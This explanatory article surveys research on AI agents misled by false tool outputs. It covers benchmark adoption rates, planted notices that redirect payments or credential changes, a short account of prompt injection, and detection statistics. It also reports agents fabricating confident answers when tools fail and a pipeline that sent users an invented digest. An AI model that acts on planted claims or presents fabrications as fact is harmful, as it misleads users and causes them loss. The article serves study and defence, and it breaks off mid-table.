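# How AI agents are misled by wrong tool outputs, and what checking costs

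## What does an agent take on trust when it uses a tool?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls tools, reads their outputs and chooses its next action. The tools can be a search engine, a database, a program that runs code, or another language model working on part of the task. Anything the agent reads from its surroundings, including tool outputs, files, web pages and logs, is an *observation*. Some observations are false. A stored price may be a week old, a column may list amounts in thousands of dollars when the agent expects dollars, or somebody may have planted a claim on a web page for the agent to find. Such a *corrupted observation* can look exactly like a sound one, and an agent that accepts it may give a wrong answer or take a wrong action even if its reasoning is correct.

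### From observation to premise

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described the loop that later became standard, in which a language model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. Given a question, the model wrote a thought about what it needed to find out, searched Wikipedia, read the first five sentences of the page that came back, and wrote another thought. It continued this way until it submitted an answer.

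Current coding agents follow the same plan. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's software agent Codex works. A program sends the model a prompt, and if the model's output includes a tool call, the program runs the tool and collects the result. The program then adds the tool calls and the model's reasoning to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model (InfoQ, 2026). The turn ends when the model produces a message for the user. OpenAI says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so the prompt may grow a great deal.

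Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, put the loop in symbols. After *i* steps the agent has a history of actions *a* and the observations *o* that they brought back:

hᵢ = (a₁, o₁, …, aᵢ, oᵢ)

Given a task *q*, it draws its next action from a policy π, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions:

aᵢ₊₁ ~ π(q, hᵢ)

The second line does not include the true state of the files or the outside world, which can affect the agent only through the observations. The agent will therefore behave the same way in two different worlds that have so far produced the same history, even if the right action in one is the wrong action in the other.

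Once an observation joins the agent's history, it becomes a premise for every later choice, because each choice depends on the whole history. The agent may know which tool or page a claim came from, but nothing in the history marks whether the claim is true. Thinking longer helps only up to a point, because in ReAct a thought changes nothing outside the model and brings back no new observation. A thought can expose a contradiction between two observations, or between an observation and something the model already knows. It can also entrench an error. If the agent reads a false figure and restates it in a thought, the figure appears twice in its context at the next step, the second time in the agent's own words.

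### The right amount, the wrong store

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces its benchmark of data-analysis tasks with an example in which someone asks an agent which store had the highest revenue. The agent has a table of stores and a tool that can compute over it. According to the table, the answer is Store B, with $450,000. The tool runs correctly, but software between the tool and the agent changes the label, so the agent reads "Store A, $450,000."

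No error message appears, and the output has the form the agent expected. The agent answers "Store A". If the user then asked who manages the leading store or requested a plan to enlarge it, the agent could do either task competently for the wrong store.

A careful agent might check whether the amount is reasonable, but the wrong answer would pass because the amount is positive, within the normal range for a store, and the actual revenue of a real store. If the tool had returned the full list with the two names swapped, the total would also have been correct. The error is in the link between the amount and the name, so only evidence about that link, such as the original row of the table, can expose it. In terms of the last section's formula, the agent needs an action whose result would differ depending on whether Store A or Store B led.

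Tao and Yin leave the source table untouched, so that evidence exists in their tasks. Outside a benchmark, it may not exist, or it may pass through the same fault. If the software swaps the names every time, running the query again returns Store A again, which looks like confirmation. An *independent check* uses evidence that the same fault or attacker would not corrupt.

### Loud and quiet errors

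The store error is dangerous because no error message comes with it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compares errors of this sort with more familiar ones. A *loud error* produces an error message, as when the tool times out, no longer exists, or rejects the call because a parameter has been renamed. A *quiet error* arrives in the expected format but has the wrong content. To produce quiet errors, Kraishan let the call succeed and then altered the result, for instance by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list.

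Tools often return wrong results for ordinary reasons, without any error message. A cache, which stores earlier results so that a program need not fetch them again, returns a value that was right last week. A tool gives a weight in pounds to an agent that expects kilograms. Somebody changes what a column in a table means and forgets to update the description that the agent reads. A query divides by the wrong total or leaves out a filter. Sub-agents, models to which the main agent hands part of the work, are another source of errors. One of them might read a long contract and report a notice period of thirty days when the actual period is ninety. Because the main agent hasn't read the contract itself, it has nothing to compare the report with.

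Even an empty result can be a silent error. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied eight weeks of failures in a personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs. In one, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. The diagnostic commands that should have revealed the reason returned nothing because they did not have the permissions they needed, and the diagnosis recorded the empty output as normal.

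A simple rule can catch some quiet errors but not others. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, contrast a timeout, which the agent can see and work around, with a negative price or a cached error page, which an agent may take as fact. A rule that prices must be positive catches the negative price, but no such rule catches the store error.

The cached error page is a real incident from Wu's system. Every night a job went through some 290 notes, had a language model extract the notable themes, and had a second model call look for connections among them. One night a malformed character in the notes cut a request short, and the server returned an explicit error, HTTP 400, the code for a request it cannot process. But the function that logged errors printed its messages into the same channel the job used to pass its data, so the cache filled with error messages instead of themes.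 The second call, instructed to find connections, produced a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. No test or monitor flagged the problem. The decisive repair was a single character sequence that sent log messages to a separate channel.

This example is imperfect because the job was a fixed sequence of model calls, with no agent choosing its own actions, and because a careful reader of the cache would have caught the error text. The error was silent only because it arrived in place of data, with no sign that the earlier step had failed. Still, the incident shows how an obvious error can become a silent one as it passes through a system. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) counts an honest "the data is unavailable" as recoverable in later steps, but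 a silent fabrication, which is what Wu's user received, as unrecoverable. Wu estimates that a person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures in the study. That figure is no guide to the share elsewhere, because it comes from 22 incidents in one system and Wu collected only failures that the automated checks had missed.

### Accident, attack and injected instructions

Any of these quiet errors could also be deliberate. Sheng and colleagues describe an agent whose user asks it to upload a payment report to a web address. While working on the task, the agent finds a false notice that the address is no longer in use and that reports should go to another one. The agent sends the report to the second address and gives the notice as its reason.

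In Sheng and colleagues' version, an adversary supplied the notice, but a page of outdated documentation could contain the same words, and the agent's history would then be identical. Deliberate errors are distributed differently from accidental ones, because an attacker can choose the claim, the timing and sometimes the corroborating evidence to do the most harm.

False data also differs from *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an order in an email to forward the whole mailbox. Those instructions are meant to divert the agent from its task. In the store example, the agent receives no such instructions and answers the user's question faithfully, but from false data.

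Developers have a rule for injected instructions. OpenAI's original Model Spec, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, told models to treat instructions inside tool outputs as information (quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to shape its Claude models, contains the same rule and also applies it to what sub-agents report back. The rule does little against false data, because agents already treat data as information. An agent can decline to obey the notice about the payment address but still believe that the old address is out of use, which is reason enough to switch.

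### Why trust is the sensible default

An agent calls a tool to get information the model lacks, such as today's exchange rate or the contents of a file, so it usually can't judge the output reliably from what it already knows.

Early experiments by Yao and colleagues show some of what tools add, though they used PaLM-540B, a 2022 model that newer ones have since surpassed. The model judged factual claims correctly 60.9% of the time with access to Wikipedia, against 56.3% when it reasoned from memory. On questions that required facts from several articles, it scored slightly lower with Wikipedia (27.4% against 29.4%) but made different kinds of mistakes. In a sample of wrong answers that the researchers read by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of the failures with Wikipedia, where 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.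 The model scored best on both tests when it combined the two sources, either falling back on memory when its searches led to no answer or turning to Wikipedia when its repeated answers from memory disagreed.

An agent can't check every tool output. A check is usually another tool call, whose output would also need checking, so the agent would never finish. Even one check per call would double the work in a task with hundreds of calls, and the results would take up part of the limited amount of text a model can read at once.

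Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, but should be more sceptical of low-quality websites. The guidance also lists checking in with people more than a simple task requires among the faults of an overcautious assistant.

A quiet error may not supply the "clear evidence" this guidance mentions, so an agent that followed it in the store example could well answer "Store A". That would not prove the guidance wrong. If the tool fails once in ten thousand calls and mistakes do little harm, accepting its output is a good policy, even though it will occasionally produce a bad answer. *Over-trust* therefore means relying on a source more than its reliability, compared with the alternatives, justifies, and believing something false is not enough to show it.

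Researchers need two numbers to measure whether an agent doubts the right observations. The *detection rate* is the share of corrupted observations that the agent, or a monitor watching it, treats as a problem. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound observations that the agent or monitor treats as a problem. Both are needed because an agent that objected to every observation would have a detection rate of 100%, but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. Kraishan measured both by having a language model judge the agents' reactions in runs with and without a planted fault, without telling the judge which runs had the fault.

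## How often do agents pass on wrong tool outputs?

The simplest way to test how a wrong tool output affects an agent is to plant one and check whether it appears in the agent's answer. The *adoption rate* is how often an agent that received corrupted content uses it in its final answer.

The most detailed figures come from *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, September 2026), a study at Seoul National University. The researchers gave 14 language models three tools: a web search, a sub-agent that summarised documents, and a code executor that ran programs the models wrote. They then falsified the tools' outputs. On average, the models adopted the most plausible errors 68.0% of the time when they came from search, 40.1% when they came from the sub-agent and 35.5% when they came from the code executor.

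### How the researchers falsified three tools

To test web search, Yang and colleagues used 418 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions that includes some whose answers change over time. The agent wrote its own queries and received up to five results for each, but another model first rewrote the results to support a wrong answer the researchers had chosen in advance. The most plausible wrong answers were real values that had once been correct or were easily confused with the correct one. For example, an agent looking for the German chancellor would read that it was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. Another version of the test used the answer to a different question, so the results named "11" as chancellor. Another used an invented name, such as Teslan Fengrave, or an absurd number, such as 54543 in place of the year 1971.

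The rewriting also removed the correct answer. An agent that searched again in different words would normally find the same false claim, so it had to rely mainly on its own memory to spot the error.

The sub-agent test used 30 research papers and 15 nineteenth-century novels. Half of the papers were too recent for any of the models to have seen in training. The agent had to summarise three of these documents. It could send the sub-agent to read each one, but it got back five sentences for each and never saw the documents. The researchers either replaced a main claim with a false one or added a false claim to the true ones. An example of a replacement is the claim that the Transformer (the design behind modern language models) relies on convolution instead of attention.

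For the code executor, the agents worked through 300 arithmetic problems. After the agent's program ran, the researchers changed every number *o* in its output to a wrong number *o′*:

o′ = s × o × r  or  o′ = s × o ÷ r,  where r = 1 + p/100

Here *p* sets the size of the error, and *s* is either 1 or −1, where −1 reverses the sign. In the milder version, *p* was between 1 and 100, so the result was off by 1% to a factor of two. In the harsher version, the factor ranged from about 2 to 101. For example, the base-2.5 logarithm of 637.1 is 7.047. With *p* = 20, the agent would read 8.456 or 5.872, or the negative of either.

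The factor stayed the same throughout a problem, so an agent could have detected the fault by asking the tool for a sum it already knew. With *p* = 20 and no change of sign, the tool would return 4.8 or 3.33 for 2 + 2. However, the prompt also told the agent to use the tool to solve the problem, so agents may have adopted some of the wrong outputs in this test because they were following that instruction.

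A language model judged whether each search answer or summary contained the planted content. It agreed with human judges on 98.5% of a sample of search answers and 94.4% of a sample of summaries. In both samples, it missed planted content more often than it wrongly reported it, so the measured rates of agents passing on planted content may be slightly too low.

### What the agents passed on

Yang and colleagues also measured the *override rate*, which is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool. To identify these questions, they ran each model three times without tools and selected the questions it answered correctly at least twice. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

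| Tool | What the researchers inserted | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | An invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | The answer to a different question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim in place of a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim added to the true ones | 27.3% | 19.9% |
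| Code executor | An error of up to a factor of two | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | An error of a factor of about 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Plausibility made a large difference in search. Agents adopted invented names and absurd numbers about three times as often as answers to a different question, perhaps because the invented names and absurd numbers were at least the right kind of answer. For a question about who was chancellor, an unfamiliar name could be correct, but "11" could not. In arithmetic, making the errors much larger lowered the adoption rate by only 11 percentage points.

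No model resisted wrong outputs from all three tools. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted only 4.9% of the milder errors from the code executor but 67.7% of the plausible wrong answers in search. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest adoption rate in search, 41.1%. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, but on the problems it could solve, it answered with the code executor's wrong number 60.2% of the time.

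The sub-agent averages are the least certain because they come from so few documents. The 95% interval for the 26.8% override rate is 14.9% to 40.7%, compared with 52.9% to 59.8% for the corresponding rate in search.

### Why the override rate is better evidence of over-trust

A model that doesn't know the answer may have good reason to rely on the tool, so a high adoption rate does not establish over-trust. The override rate excludes such cases by covering only questions that the agent's *fallback*, meaning what it can do without the tool's evidence, would have answered correctly. For example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading falsified search results.

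The two rates together show how much a model's own knowledge protected it. The 14 models answered 54.7% of the search questions correctly from memory. If we treat the averages as though they described a single model, the adoption rate on the questions it could not answer comes to roughly

(68.0 − 0.547 × 56.4) ÷ 0.453 ≈ 82%

against 56.4% on the questions it could. Knowing the answer therefore helped, but the wrong search result still won more often than not.

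Even so, an override is not always a mistake in judgment, because the agent didn't have the researchers' answer key. Six of the models answered 94.2% of the same questions correctly when the search results were accurate, far more than the 14 models managed from memory. An agent that knew only these two accuracy rates would do well to side with the search results whenever they disagreed with its memory. It would then have a high override rate on the questions where the researchers had planted an error.

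The clearest signs of over-trust are therefore the overrides in which the output itself gave the agent a reason to doubt it. These were rare when search results answered a different question (6.6%). They were much more common when the code executor's answer was at least double or at most half the true value (22.7%), on problems the models could solve to three decimal places without help.

### Harder tasks and stronger models

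Most of what people ask of agents is harder than looking up one fact or working out one sum, so Yang and colleagues tried longer tasks on smaller groups of models. On questions where the agent had to connect two to four facts through search, the adoption rate was 58.9% and the override rate was 47.3%. Both rates were about 21% on mathematical word problems with awkwardly large numbers, but Gemma 4 12B adopted only 1.7% of the executor's wrong results while DeepSeek V4 Flash adopted 36.4%.

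The highest rates came from multiple-choice questions about long texts. The sub-agent read the text and sent back a report of eight to ten sentences, in which the researchers had replaced the decisive sentence. Agents chose the planted answer 94.7% of the time, with an override rate of 91.9%. That override rate is weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks, because the study counted a question as one the model could answer if it was right in at least two of three attempts. A model that made a new random guess each time would meet that standard on about 16% of questions. Without the report, the models were right 40.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. With an unaltered report, they scored 99.2%, so they had good reason to trust the report over a guess.

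In another test, the agent needed two tools. It had to look up a literary fact through search or a sub-agent, find the matching value in a table, and use the code executor to calculate with it. With correct outputs, six models averaged 98.4% accuracy using search and 98.8% using the sub-agent. When the researchers falsified the outputs of both tools, accuracy fell to 19.8% and 26.2%. Either error alone was enough to make the answer wrong. In the search version, agents adopted the false fact 62.6% of the time and the false calculation 52.7% of the time. If the two were independent, an agent would avoid both errors in 0.374 × 0.473, or about 18%, of tasks, which is close to the measured 19.8%.

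Most of the 14 models in the main study are small or openly available ones. Yang and colleagues therefore ran the plausible search errors on four stronger models, using 90 of the questions:

| Model | Runs that received the planted answer | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75 of 90 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54 of 90 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 of 90 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
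| Grok 4.6 | 90 of 90 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These override rates are well below the main study's 56.4% average, but a falsified search still displaced a correct answer at least a third of the time. The test is too small to rank the four models. Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for instance, has a 95% interval from 13.6% to 54.5%.

The adoption rates are a poor basis for ranking the four models because they leave out runs in which the planted answer never reached the agent. Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest rate, with 32 adoptions in the 54 runs where the planted answer reached it. Over all 90 questions, though, it adopted the planted answer on 36%, the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and less than Grok 4.6's 49%.

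A small test on medical images shows the same effect. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 called a falsified image-analysis tool in 8 of 15 cases. Its error rate was 20.0% over all 15 cases and 37.5% over the 8 in which it saw the false finding. The overall rate is lower because it includes the seven cases in which the model didn't call the tool, so the 37.5% rate is the one that measures how the model treats a false output.

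### EnvTrustBench: false claims with the truth within reach

In the Seoul search test, the agent could rarely find the right answer outside its own memory. Sheng and colleagues built EnvTrustBench to test cases where the agent could look up the truth. In one scenario, the agent must decide whether to replace a password-like credential. The status record, the approval board and the company's policy all indicate that the credential should stay as it is, but the agent also comes across a notice claiming that it has expired and needs replacing immediately. An agent that records a decision to replace the credential has completed the "false path".

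The researchers wrote 11 scenarios of this kind, such as restoring a backup, fixing a software build and approving a database change. For each scenario, an automated generator produced a complete case: the files, the outside sources, the user's request and a program to score the result. The researchers then ran the case five times on each of 14 combinations of a model and a *scaffold*, the program that runs the loop around the model, such as Claude Code or Codex. The generator used a summary of those runs to write the next case. After five rounds there were 55 cases and 14 × 55 × 5 = 3,850 runs.

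Agents completed the false path in 3,206 of those runs, or 83.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code did best, at 55.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a scaffold called OpenClaw did worst, at 96.4%. The scaffold could matter a good deal: Qwen3.6-Plus took the false path 67.3% of the time in Codex and 89.5% in OpenClaw. (The project's web page, EnvTrustBench's *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale*, gives slightly different rates for most combinations but the same total.)

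Even the best combination was inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never took the false path in the database scenario but always took it when choosing the source for a billing job. In one database case, it read a downloaded script presented as authorising the change, found that running it would overwrite the decision file, and checked the official records before deciding.

The 83.3% figure comes from cases that Sheng and colleagues describe as stress tests, in which every run contained a misleading claim written to fit the task. It therefore doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. If one task in a hundred contained such a claim, and agents followed it as often as they did here, about 0.8% of tasks would be spoiled. Nobody knows whether one in a hundred is close to the real rate. The feedback between rounds may also have raised the 83.3% figure, since a generator that learns which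 claims fooled the agents can write more like them.

Sheng and colleagues also don't report how agents perform on the same EnvTrustBench cases without the false claim. They expect agents to succeed when nothing misleads them, but some agents might have chosen the wrong option anyway because the instructions were unclear or the task was hard. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many failures the false claim caused.

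### Why the studies' rates cannot be averaged

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each model with and without disturbances. They took existing agent tasks, tuned a noise generator to do as much damage as possible to OpenAI's o3 while keeping the tasks solvable, and then applied it to other models. Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8% relative to the undisturbed runs. On one set of customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 61% when its tools were noisy. The 20.8% fall can't be compared directly with the 83.3% figure, because the disturbances included confusing users and obvious errors as well as false data. The most damaging tool problem was an obvious one, a tool that failed to run. Also, an agent that would have failed a task anyway adds nothing to the fall in accuracy, however readily it accepts false data.

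Rates vary almost as much within a single benchmark. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on simulated shop and airline tasks, using only tasks that the model had first completed without a fault. When the tool output gave a return date before the outbound flight, agents accepted the impossible date in all 149 runs. When it gave the wrong payment type, agents accepted it in 59% of runs. In both cases, the same output also contained information that contradicted the false value.

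An adoption rate can also combine agents that ignored evidence with agents that had not seen any. In another of He and colleagues' tests, the airline's system reported that it had changed a booking when it had not, and agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. The agent had already seen the unchanged booking, and so disregarded evidence, in only 17 of the 101. In 27 others it checked the booking only after relying on the report, and in 57 it never checked.

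An average of these rates would have no clear meaning. Depending on the study, the agent fails if it repeats a planted answer, records a wrong decision, or no longer completes a task. The studies also divide by different totals and give the agent different chances of discovering the truth. Even if they matched on all of this, the average would mostly reflect which errors the researchers chose to plant, because they did not sample them from the errors that tools make in practice.

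### Which models the evidence covers

The newest models with published results are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, November 2026), agents queried a catalogue of 400 records for the number of records that met two or three conditions. The catalogue's software mishandled the request, for example by ignoring one condition, and returned a normal-looking number. No model could know the right number from memory, so this test has no override rate.

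| Model | Correct without a fault | Wrong with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.6% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.1% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.7% | 59.0% |
| Average of seven open models | 84.9% | 74.0% |

The clean runs show that the tasks were not simply too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the clean runs, but it gave a wrong number more often than any other model when the catalogue was faulty. Dip and colleagues found the same weakness on nine real public databases when they changed the name of one search filter in the documentation. The three GPT-5.6 models then reported a wrong count 57.8% of the time, and the open models did so 89.8% of the time.

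There appear to be no comparable results for models released since September 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents on collaborative software projects, gives that month as the release date for all three. The older results give little basis for guessing how the newer models would do. In the Seoul search test, stronger models had lower override rates than the average, but in the catalogue test, the most accurate of the three GPT-5.6 models did worst.

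## How well do agents notice wrong outputs, once false alarms are counted?

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate beside it, since an agent could reach 100% by objecting to everything.

Each output leads to one of four outcomes:

| | Agent objects | Agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted output | Hit | Miss |
| Sound output | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate, also called the detection rate, is the share of corrupted outputs that the agent flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags. The remaining outputs in each group are misses and correct acceptances, so these two rates describe the agent's whole record. A study that plants an error in every run measures only the hit rate.

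An overall accuracy score doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on how many trials of each kind the researchers included. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models that read images confirm false claims about location, rejects accuracy for this reason. A model that always answered "no" would be right about every false claim.

False alarms can spoil a remedy that otherwise looks useful. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* describes a monitor, a second language model that could veto an agent's final answer if it judged the answer to be made up. In an early version, 46 of the monitor's 118 vetoes blocked wrong answers and 39 blocked correct ones.

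### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

Two agents are hard to compare when one has both more hits and more false alarms. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separately measures how well an agent distinguishes corrupted outputs from correct ones and how readily it objects. The theory assumes that each output seems more or less suspicious to the agent, that corrupted outputs seem more suspicious on average, and that the agent objects when suspicion passes a threshold. A lower threshold brings more hits and more false alarms. To get more hits without more false alarms, the agent has to become better at telling the two kinds of output apart.

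*Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well the agent tells them apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1, 16% into about −1 and 97.7% into about 2. An agent with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2. An agent that objects equally often to corrupted and sound outputs has a d′ of 0, whether it objects to 5% or 95% of them.

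The *criterion*, c, describes the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula as

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the agent is reluctant to object, and a negative c means that it objects readily.

Two models can have nearly the same accuracy but need opposite corrections. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini on a test of deciding when to call a tool. Their accuracies, averaged over the cases that needed a call and those that did not, were 65% and 64%. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

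Researchers can shift a model's threshold without making it more discerning. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked language models whether texts were written by AI. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% shifted the threshold towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, while sensitivity stayed roughly the same. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share was stated. Dong and colleagues shifted the threshold by adjusting models' internal activity and by further training. Neither method significantly changed sensitivity.

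Neither study was about wrong tool outputs, but the same thing could happen with them. If a new prompt raises an agent's detection rate, the agent may have become better at spotting errors, or it may just be flagging more outputs, right or wrong. The only way to tell is to also run the agent on correct outputs and count the false alarms.

### Loud and quiet errors in 1,920 runs

Kraishan included such runs in a study of 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and vehicles. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in one version that reasons at length before acting and one that does not.

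Each faulty run had one error at a chosen point. The error was either quiet or one of three loud types: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. Including the clean runs, there were 1,920 runs in total. Kraishan dropped 226 of them because the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

A language model judged whether an agent had noticed a problem by reading one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next. Kraishan first tried to separate agents that acknowledged a problem from agents that noticed something odd and explained it away, but the judge's labels didn't match hand-coded labels well enough. The final measure was only whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Kraishan and the judge agreed on 85.9% of the 92 runs they both coded. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect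 agreement.

That is good enough to compare large groups of runs, though random coding errors would tend to make the groups look more alike than they are. The measure also misses agents that notice an error and say nothing. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) found that some mathematical agents recomputed a wrong result and gave the right answer without mentioning the error.

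Kraishan's main results were:

| Tool output | Runs | Treated as a problem | 95% interval | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud error | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1% | 1.98 |
| Quiet error | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% | 0.84 |
| No error | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% | |

The values of d′ are our own calculation from the pooled rates:

Loud errors: z(91.3%) − z(26.8%) = 1.36 − (−0.62) = 1.98

Quiet errors: z(58.8%) − z(26.8%) = 0.22 − (−0.62) = 0.84

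Agents noticed 58.8% of quiet errors, but they also objected to 26.8% of the outputs that had nothing wrong with them. The 26.8% excludes clean runs in which the tool returned a real error of its own, such as a failed login, because agents were right to mention those.

A formula from Stanislaw and Todorov converts d′ into how often an agent would choose correctly if it saw one sound and one corrupted output side by side and had to pick the corrupted one. A d′ of 0.84 corresponds to about 72% correct and a d′ of 1.98 to about 92%, compared with 50% for guessing.

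The error message seems to account for most of the difference in how often agents notice loud faults and quiet errors. Agents noticed the three loud faults at nearly the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%, even though the faults require different responses, such as a retry after a timeout or a new plan when a tool is missing. Timeouts and quiet errors both occurred at the second step in the median run, so timing does not explain the gap.

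### What the pooled figures hide

The 0.84 is calculated from the combined runs of several models, so it is not the sensitivity of any particular agent. Half of the 1,920 runs came from the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, because Kraishan ran both a second time with an added instruction to check each result. Stanislaw and Todorov advise combining data only from subjects with comparable sensitivity and bias, and these models may well differ in both.

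Pooling results across agents can make them look worse at noticing wrong outputs than any one of them is. Suppose two agents both have a d′ of 2. One objects readily, with 97.7% hits and 50% false alarms, and the other objects reluctantly, with 50% hits and 2.3% false alarms. Averaging their rates gives 73.9% hits and 26.1% false alarms, which is a d′ of only 1.28.

Tasks differ too, which is why the interval for quiet errors is so wide. Combining the least favourable ends of the two intervals gives a d′ of about 0.2, and the most favourable ends give about 1.5. That range is wider than a proper 95% interval would be, but it shows that the second decimal place of d′ has little meaning.

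The calculation also assumes that suspicion varies as much among sound outputs as among corrupted ones. It might vary more among corrupted ones, since some wrong values are absurd and others nearly right. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the measure that allows for this. If the spread for sound outputs were 0.7 times that for corrupted ones, the quiet figure would become about 0.90 and the loud figure about 1.82, so the gap would remain large. Researchers cannot work out the true ratio from a single pair of rates. They would need the agents to score how suspicious each output seemed.

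The clean runs were also an imperfect match because the judge looked at the midpoint of the agent's work in them, whereas quiet errors usually occurred early. If agents complain more at some stages of a task than at others, part of the measured difference comes from when the judge looked.

### Reasoning models noticed less

Many people would expect a model that deliberates longer to catch more errors. When Kraishan compared each reasoning model with its sibling on the same tasks and faults, the reasoning models noticed fewer:

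| Model family | Reasoning version noticed | Other version noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.0% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek | 78.6% | 82.5% |
| Qwen | 67.5% | 84.0% |

Across all 450 pairs, the reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the non-reasoning versions but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both recovered from faults about equally often. Only the Qwen result is reliable on its own. The Claude difference disappears under another reasonable statistical model, and DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

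These figures come only from runs with faults, so they can't show that reasoning lowers sensitivity (d′). The reasoning models may have had a higher threshold for objecting. If they also raised fewer false alarms, their d′ could be as high as that of their non-reasoning counterparts, or higher.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, however, reports that removing the written reasoning from four agents whose tools had failed raised the share of runs ending in a confident wrong answer from 17.3% to 25.6%. The share of correct answers hardly changed. Without reasoning, agents made up answers when they would otherwise have admitted failure.

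The two results are compatible. One experiment takes reasoning away from a model, while Kraishan's compares models that differ in training, all of them prompted to work step by step. Some reasoning probably helps an agent avoid building on bad data, but the reasoning version of a model isn't necessarily the safer choice. All six of Kraishan's models date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison may not hold for current ones.

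### Noticing and recovering

Kraishan's evidence that noticing an error leads to a better result is weak. An agent counted as recovered if it left the simulated environment in the same state as a separate clean run by the same model. Agents recovered 55.6% of the time when they noticed the fault and 55.7% when they did not.

That comparison is misleading because the faults differ. Agents nearly always noticed a missing tool but recovered from it in only 39.9% of runs. They noticed quiet errors much less often but recovered in 60.4% of runs. Among runs with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high when the agent noticed the fault, which would turn a 55% chance into about 65%. When Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, the factor fell to 1.29, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

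The 60.4% recovery rate can miss harm from quiet errors because it compares only the final state of the environment. By that measure, quiet errors did almost no harm, since even two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. But the altered result changed what the agent read and left the environment intact, so an agent that looked up a share price, received a wrong figure and passed it on to the user would still count as having recovered.

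### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose somebody relied on these agents to warn of quiet errors. How often a warning was right would depend on the *base rate*, the share of all outputs that are in fact corrupted. With base rate *b*, hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*,

share of alarms that are right = bH ÷ [bH + (1 − b)F]

If 1% of 10,000 outputs were quietly wrong, then at Kraishan's pooled rates the agents would object to about 59 of the 100 wrong outputs and about 2,653 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 59 of the 2,712 alarms, or about 2%, would be right.

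| Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59 | 2,653 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
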